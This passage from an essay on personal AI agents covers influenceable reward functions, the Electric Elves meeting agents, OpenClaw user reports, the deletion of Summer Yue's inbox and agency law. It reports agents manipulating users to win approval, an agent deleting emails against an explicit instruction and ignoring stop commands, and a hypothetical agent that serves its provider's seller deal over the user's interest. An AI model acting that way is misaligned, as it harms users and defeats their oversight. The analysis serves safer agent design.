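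Two years later, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) set out the general problem. In its model, the world is in state s and the person is in cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the agent takes action a, the world and the person move to states s′ and θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The person evaluates that step as R_θ(s, a, s′). Reinforcement learning usually assumes a single reward function, but here the agent's action can change θ, so the designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring the result.

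An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that decision. Nora rates an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with a television series at 2. Her agent can arrange two evenings with friends in a five-day week, which gives 2 × 10 + 3 × 2 = 26 points. Alternatively, it can fill all five evenings with series. That gives 10 points a week at first, but suppose that after four weeks she has developed a taste for them and rates each such evening at 8, or 40 points a week. Over 12 weeks, the totals are:

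| Values used for scoring | Two evenings with friends | Series every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Those she started with | 312 | 120 |
| Those she holds each week | 312 | 360 |
| Those she ends up with | 312 | 480 |

An agent scored each week by her values at the time does better by changing her, as long as it plans at least nine weeks ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for simple cases where the agent can make one irreversible change to a person. An agent that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the best average reward after it is higher than the best without it. They argue that recommenders trained on long-term clicks are scored roughly this way.

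Planning over a shorter period would stop Nora's agent, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes people distrust later recommendations, so only a system that plans over a short period would choose it.

Scoring the agent by the person's final values is worse, because the agent then gets credit even for the weeks when Nora was miserable. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is similar, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that models trained on user feedback could learn to manipulate the users whose approval was easy to win that way, even when they were a very small minority.

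Scoring by the starting values has two faults, though it looks safe in the table. First, it can lock people into those values. If a therapy chatbot learns a man's values while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them. Second, it can make people unhappy in pursuit of an old ambition. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An agent that scored outcomes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

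They compared eight ways of scoring and found faults in all of them. The most cautious allows a plan only if every version of the person that the agent could bring about would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing. This rules out the television plan, which scores 120 under Nora's starting values, against 312 for doing nothing. In several of their examples, though, it rules out everything except doing nothing. The examples are tiny, and they assume the agent knows exactly what each version of the person wants. Carroll and colleagues reply, reasonably, that uncertainty would only make the problem harder.

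### Which self should count

The numbers in the table would be the same if the agent had got Nora to swim instead of watching the series, and she had disliked swimming for four weeks and then loved it. That seems much less sinister, and most people would welcome it, especially if she had asked the agent to do it. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that changing the story around one of their examples can make the influence look desirable while the mathematics stays the same. The objection to the television plan must therefore depend partly on how the change came about, such as whether Nora knew what the agent was doing and could have stopped it.

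Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give a person's past, present and future selves. The case for the present self is that she gives the instructions, and that overruling her for the sake of a past or possible future self is paternalistic. The later self has more experience, but people often come to like whatever they end up with, so her approval may show only that she has adapted.

Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should give weight to their past, present and future values. In Nora's case, if the agent counts only her starting and final values, it will choose the television plan once the final ones get more than about 53 per cent of the weight. A small disagreement about the weights would reverse the decision, and the calculation leaves out how she came to like television.

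Some decisions change what a person cares about even when no software is involved. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone deciding whether to have a first child can't know what it will be like for them, and that becoming a parent may change their deepest preferences. They therefore can't choose well by imagining each outcome and asking which they would prefer. Paul also objects to relying on how satisfied other parents are, because that would mean setting aside their own point of view on one of the most personal decisions of their life. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

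If Paul is right, an agent can't make such a decision for Nora by fitting a utility function to her past choices, even if that function accurately predicts which flights she prefers. Nor can it rely on predicting her later approval, because she might be glad of her choice either way. It could still find out what childcare costs and put her in touch with parents who disagree with one another.

People sometimes try to commit their future selves to their current wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If she has a craving she will regret giving in to, refusing is what she wanted the assistant to do. If she has recovered, or has decided that a longer life without burgers isn't worth it, the assistant is enforcing wishes she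 no longer has.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a harder case. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her to agree. Many readers feel that she still owes something to the young man when the older one asks her to break that promise. A delegate that controls someone's money could be in her position.

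Alice has a stronger claim to be able to cancel the arrangement when the agent's refusal takes more away from her. If her assistant only refuses to order the burger, she can walk to the shop, but if it also controls her bank card, it has far more power over her. When she makes the commitment, she could set what it covers, when it ends, and how long she must wait after asking to be released. A two-day wait would outlast most cravings for a burger, but it wouldn't help the young socialist, whose later self would wait two days and keep the land.

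## Finding, correcting and answering for misreadings

Between June and December 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California let software agents manage its meetings. The system, Electric Elves, gave each of about ten people an agent named Friday, which tracked them through their calendar, their computer activity, infrared signals in the building and a GPS receiver on a handheld organiser (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, *Electric Elves*, 2002). When someone seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It could also order their lunch and volunteer them to give a talk. Colleagues sitting in the meeting room quickly noticed mistakes.

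### Cancelled meetings

Friday first learned in the same way as CAP, the calendar manager at Carnegie Mellon. It asked its user what to do, recorded a dozen facts about the situation, and fitted a decision tree to the answers. A second tree, fitted to whether the user wanted Friday to handle such cases alone in future, determined when to ask. But users were often too busy to reply, and Friday waited indefinitely while everyone else wasted their time. The designers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own best guess. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, list four of the failures that followed:

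- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The unwanted presentation is the clearest misreading. With the 50 delays, by contrast, the agent correctly applied a rule it had learned from its user, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

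The designers replaced the single handover with a plan. At each step the user could have the decision for a set time, the agent could take it, or the agent could buy time by delaying the meeting. For a plan that asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, a simplified version of their calculation is:

value = p × (Q_user − W_answer) + (1 − p) × (Q_agent − W_T)

Here p is the probability that the user answers before T. Q_user and Q_agent measure how good the user's and the agent's decisions are likely to be, allowing for the harm mistakes would do. W_answer is what the others lose, on average, by waiting when the user answers before T, and W_T is what they lose by waiting until T.

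No single plan suited every meeting, so Friday recalculated as its user moved about. When the user had an active part in a small meeting and was still in their office, acting at once scored 14.8 on the designers' scale, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. When the user had a passive part in a large meeting and was away from the department, acting at once and asking first both scored 14.6, and adding a delay cut the score to 7.7. One of Friday's plans was to ask five minutes before the meeting, wait when the meeting was due to start, and announce a 15-minute delay five minutes later. A built-in limit stopped it from delaying any meeting more than three times. Users could add their own rules, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

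Over the seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that after the redesign the agents never repeated the four failures, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The people judging the results had built the system, and they had no comparison group. Little of the improvement came from better knowledge of the users. Tambe's agent may have had no better estimate of what he wanted, but it now treated wrongly cancelling a meeting as a very serious error, so it asked him or delayed the meeting instead.

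Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others disliked having their location shown on a web page. The 2008 retrospective *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* lists privacy and social norms among the problems the designers had not anticipated.

### What OpenClaw users reported

Today's agents have far more users, and many of them describe their experiences in public. OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts and label each one with the main value at stake, whether the agent had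 met it, the part of the agent involved, and any outcome the writer described. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 described an outcome.

Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts. Its accuracy was 90 to 99 per cent, depending on the type of label, though it was less reliable for rare categories. The checkers could see the model's labels before entering their own, which probably raised agreement.

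Five of the 21 values accounted for 71 per cent of the posts. They were autonomy, dependability, affordability, careful use of resources, and whether ordinary people could use the agent at all. The value was met in 55 per cent of all the posts, but the share varied a great deal with the outcome that people described:

| Outcome described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76% |
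| Whether the task got done, and how well | 18,646 | 68% |
| Money and metered resources used | 6,955 | 35% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 11% |

People were fairly happy with the agent's results but unhappy about what it took to run it. One user discovered that they were paying for "48 heartbeats a day", which were the agent's regular checks for anything it had to do. Another complained that it kept asking permission for things they had just told it to do. A third ran it on a machine with no screen, where the requests for approval never appeared. Users who set limits beforehand or read a record afterwards seldom minded the effort, but questions in the middle of a task annoyed them if they had already answered or had no way to reply.

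These figures don't measure how often agents misread people. Ma and colleagues use "value" for anything a person considers important, including a low bill, and none of their categories separates an agent that misjudged its user from one that broke down. Most of the posts about risk described access the writer had granted the agent, such as to company files, rather than actual harm.

Posts also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody counted the tasks. A thousand complaints about deleted files could come from ten thousand tasks or ten million. One angry user may have written twenty of them. OpenClaw's early adopters were also unusual people, and they posted about what they found worth telling. Most importantly, users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

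### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on an unimportant test inbox, but it started deleting emails from her real one. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the screenshots she posted of the orders it had ignored.

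The reports agree on the main events, but they all seem to be based on Yue's own posts, and they differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports hundreds. Fortune (2026) quotes an academic who told a trade conference that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox", which looks like an exaggeration.

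The likely cause is compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses the earlier part of a long session, and here it apparently dropped the instruction to wait. Yue thought the size of her real inbox had triggered this, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Nobody has published an independent reconstruction.

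Whatever the exact cause, this wasn't a misreading of Yue's values. She had stated her rule, and the agent broke it. Even if she had wanted to lose every one of those emails, it should have waited. The distinction matters because each kind of fault needs a different remedy:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misread values | The agent archives letters from Nora's old friends because she rarely answers them | Correct its estimate of what she cares about |
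| Lost instruction | She told it to archive nothing without asking, and the instruction dropped out of a long session | Keep the rule outside the conversation, where the software enforces it |
| Technical fault | It means to archive one letter and a faulty command archives the whole folder | Repair the command |

More personal data would not have helped Yue. A stricter rule about asking first would have protected her inbox, but it wouldn't help Nora's agent learn which letters she treasures.

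To find out which fault occurred, Nora could ask the agent what it thinks she would want done with a letter from Zoe. If it predicts that she would keep the letter, its estimate of her values is probably right and the fault is elsewhere. The test isn't conclusive, because a language model's stated view of its user may not guide its actions, as the experiments on flight recommendations showed.

### Five repairs, in order

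Correcting a misreading starts with a log, which has to include what the agent did and what it turned down, the facts and estimates it relied on, and who made each choice. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists principles that would require automated decisions to be traceable and reasoned. The reasons are harder to guarantee because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, researchers still can't reliably establish what a language model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. A plausible reason in the log may therefore not be the real one.

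A log also lets people test a new rule on old cases. The Electric Elves team wanted to replace the elaborate program that decided when to stop taking bids from possible speakers, and they thought three lines of code would do. They ran the short version on the records of three past auctions. It closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent of the time left, close enough to the original's 25, 14 and 29 per cent. Nora could test a correction to her agent in the same way, by checking which of last year's decisions it would change.

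An agent can also give the user a profile to edit, as some commercial products do, including ChatGPT with its summary page. Friday's users entered rules through a form in daily life, but nobody measured how many mistakes this prevented. A profile helps only with errors that the user can recognise when reading it. Nora would immediately notice that "lives near the airport" was wrong, but she might accept "values her time highly" without realising that the agent takes this to mean $60 an hour.

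Reversible actions limit the damage in the meantime. An agent that misjudges which emails to discard does much less harm if it moves them to a folder for 30 days than if it deletes them. Friday's delays worked on this principle and are among the few repairs that have been used in practice for months, though the 50 postponements inconvenienced the people who sat through them. Some actions can't be reversed. If Nora's agent declines Zoe's farewell dinner, it can send a second message, but Zoe will already have read the first.

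Undoing an action doesn't correct the misreading that caused it. After Nora took three fast flights, her agent assigned a probability of 0.95 to her valuing an hour at $60. Suppose it then books a fourth with her own money, and she cancels it and takes the slow one. If the agent treats her switch as just another choice, the probability falls to 0.82. Its average estimate of the value of her time is still about $53 an hour, so it will book the same fast flight next month and she will have to cancel again.

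The agent needs to learn that her employer paid for the first three bookings. It then gives those bookings almost no weight, so the probability returns to 0.5, and her choice of the slow flight lowers it to 0.20. The agent now estimates that her time is worth about $28 an hour, so it stops booking flights that cost $33 for each hour saved. Asking her "Why did you cancel?" would probably have revealed that her employer had paid for the earlier flights. After correcting its estimate, the agent should check its log for other decisions that relied on the old figure, such as the taxis it ordered to save her ten minutes.

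Some evidence suggests that software can make this kind of correction. Rich's book recommender Grundy and the house-building assistant AssistanceZero both did so, but in small, well-defined settings. HabitusMem had particular trouble with preferences that users had withdrawn. Finding and reversing everything that followed from a wrong estimate of someone's values is still only a proposal.

The last resort is revocation, or taking away the agent's authority. Complete revocation would end its saved logins, standing approvals, scheduled tasks and any helper programs it had started. Products offer parts of this, such as disconnecting an app. Yue's experience suggests that stopping an agent shouldn't depend on it obeying a message. Cutting off its access at the email service would work even if the agent ignored her, though it couldn't restore what was already gone.

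Ma and colleagues propose measures that users could set up before a task begins, including a spending limit that the agent can't exceed, narrow access by default, approvals that last as long as the user intended, and a user-written test of whether the work is finished. They derived these measures from complaints and haven't tested them. They say that nothing in their data shows that a narrower default would have prevented an incident.

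### Errors that nobody notices

All five repairs depend on someone noticing a problem. A deleted inbox is hard to miss, but the people with weaker agents in Project Deal gave no sign of noticing that they had done worse. In the OpenClaw posts, one user warned that free models "don't always fail loudly" and sometimes return an empty placeholder as if it were finished work. Misreadings that lead an agent to turn things down are even harder to notice, because the user has missed an opportunity rather than lost something they already had.

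If the agent learns from complaints, this also distorts what it learns. Suppose it wrongly accepts ten invitations in a year and wrongly declines ten others. Nora notices nine of the wrong acceptances, because she has to go or make her excuses, but only one of the wrongly declined invitations, when she runs into the host. The agent therefore gets nine corrections for accepting and one for declining. It learns to decline more often, so Nora complains less and its performance appears to improve on its own record, even though she sees fewer people than she would like.

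Random checks like those suggested for bookings would help if they also covered what the agent turned down. But a friend may be better at detecting misreadings. If Nora stopped coming to dinner, Zoe would notice long before Nora's agent did.

### When there is no agent to pay

The law has dealt for centuries with people who make mistakes when acting for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a human agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100. The agent may choose the courier, because the law gives agents *implied authority* to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. If the agent spends $150 and this exceeds their authority, they owe the extra $50.

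Human agents have several duties to their principals:

- **Obedience.** They must follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority.
- **Loyalty.** They must act for the principal's benefit. An agent sent to buy goods for $10,000 who gets them for $9,000 can't keep the difference.
- **Care.** They must do the work with reasonable competence and diligence.
- **Information.** They must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know.

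*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that principals, in return, must cover the costs of agents who act within their authority, and that the law also protects third parties, who need to know whom they are really dealing with.

Software can't owe anyone money. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as agents. *Governing AI Agents* finds that most scholars seem to agree, though some would treat a program as an agent when a person uses it like one. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman raises a difficulty for that minority. When an agent exceeds its authority, the agent is generally liable instead of the principal. If the agent is a program, this rule assigns liability to something that isn't a legal person.

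So the loss has to fall on the user, the seller or the company that provides the agent. If the agent is treated as a tool, the loss falls first on the user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. If Nora's agent buys the wrong bicycle from an honest seller, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy. A business also bears the loss when the software is its own. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

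The user may then try to recover the money from the provider. The outcome will often depend on the provider's terms for purchases the user never approved, within the limits of consumer law. Even when the terms are clear, it can be hard to show that the agent exceeded its authority. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including fees. In a shortage caused by bird flu, some people would rather pay a high price than go without. To decide whether the purchase was authorised, a court would have to work out what the user would reasonably have wanted, which is the same problem the agent faced.

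In April 2025 the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted 25 model articles on "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. They cover how companies should design and supply these assistants and when suppliers are liable to third parties, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The articles are a proposal to legislators and are not yet binding. The principles that Rodriguez de las Heras lists would place the risks of automated decisions on the "operator". With a personal agent, the operator could be Nora, who gave it the task, or the company that runs it and can change its behaviour overnight.

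### A duty of loyalty for providers

Since fines and disgrace don't work on software, several scholars would place an agent's duties on the people behind it. *Governing AI Agents* proposes dividing liability among those who design, operate and use agents. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for treating conversational agents as *fiduciaries*, the legal term for those who must put another's interests first, as a doctor must with a patient. The law protects patients because they can't easily judge a doctor's advice, and someone who didn't see how their agent compared forty flights is in a similar position.

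Riedl and Desai show how a provider could take advantage of this. A user asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for at a price they had accepted, and has no reason to suspect anything. Better training in following instructions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent followed the instruction. A general duty of loyalty would cover the case even if Nora hadn't thought to forbid it. It would also cover a provider that used what it had learned from her email to sell her things.

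One objection is that loyalty is hard to translate into software. *Governing AI Agents* concedes that this is, at some level, the whole problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A company can't promise to act in Nora's best interests if nobody can say whether an evening with Zoe is better for her than an evening working on the grant application. A strict duty of loyalty might even push providers to overrule users for the users' own good.

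Loyalty to one person can also harm others. An agent loyal to Toffler's adulterer would help him deceive his wife, and *Governing AI Agents* argues that agents should answer to wider interests than their users'. Conflicts can also arise because one company's agents may act for both the buyer and the seller, as Anthropic's models did in Project Deal, whereas human agents are not allowed to help the other side in a deal. At the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, a speaker, Tang, warned that some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation, and asked whether traders would be treated fairly when a customer's assistant behaved unpredictably.

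Most of these objections are much weaker against a narrower duty. A law could forbid undisclosed payments from sellers, forbid the use of a user's private information against that user, and require the provider to disclose any conflict of interest. None of this requires a theory of what is good for Nora. An investigator with access to the agent's log could find the $425 offer and the deal with the other seller.

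A narrow duty of loyalty wouldn't cover the purchase of the racing bicycle that Nora hardly rides, because the agent that bought it misjudged her but had no conflict of interest. The duty of care fits better. A human agent is liable for a bad guess only if it was careless. A court could similarly ask whether a provider had tested the agent on expensive decisions as well as routine ones, kept users' stated limits somewhere that a long session couldn't erase them, and provided a stop button that worked.
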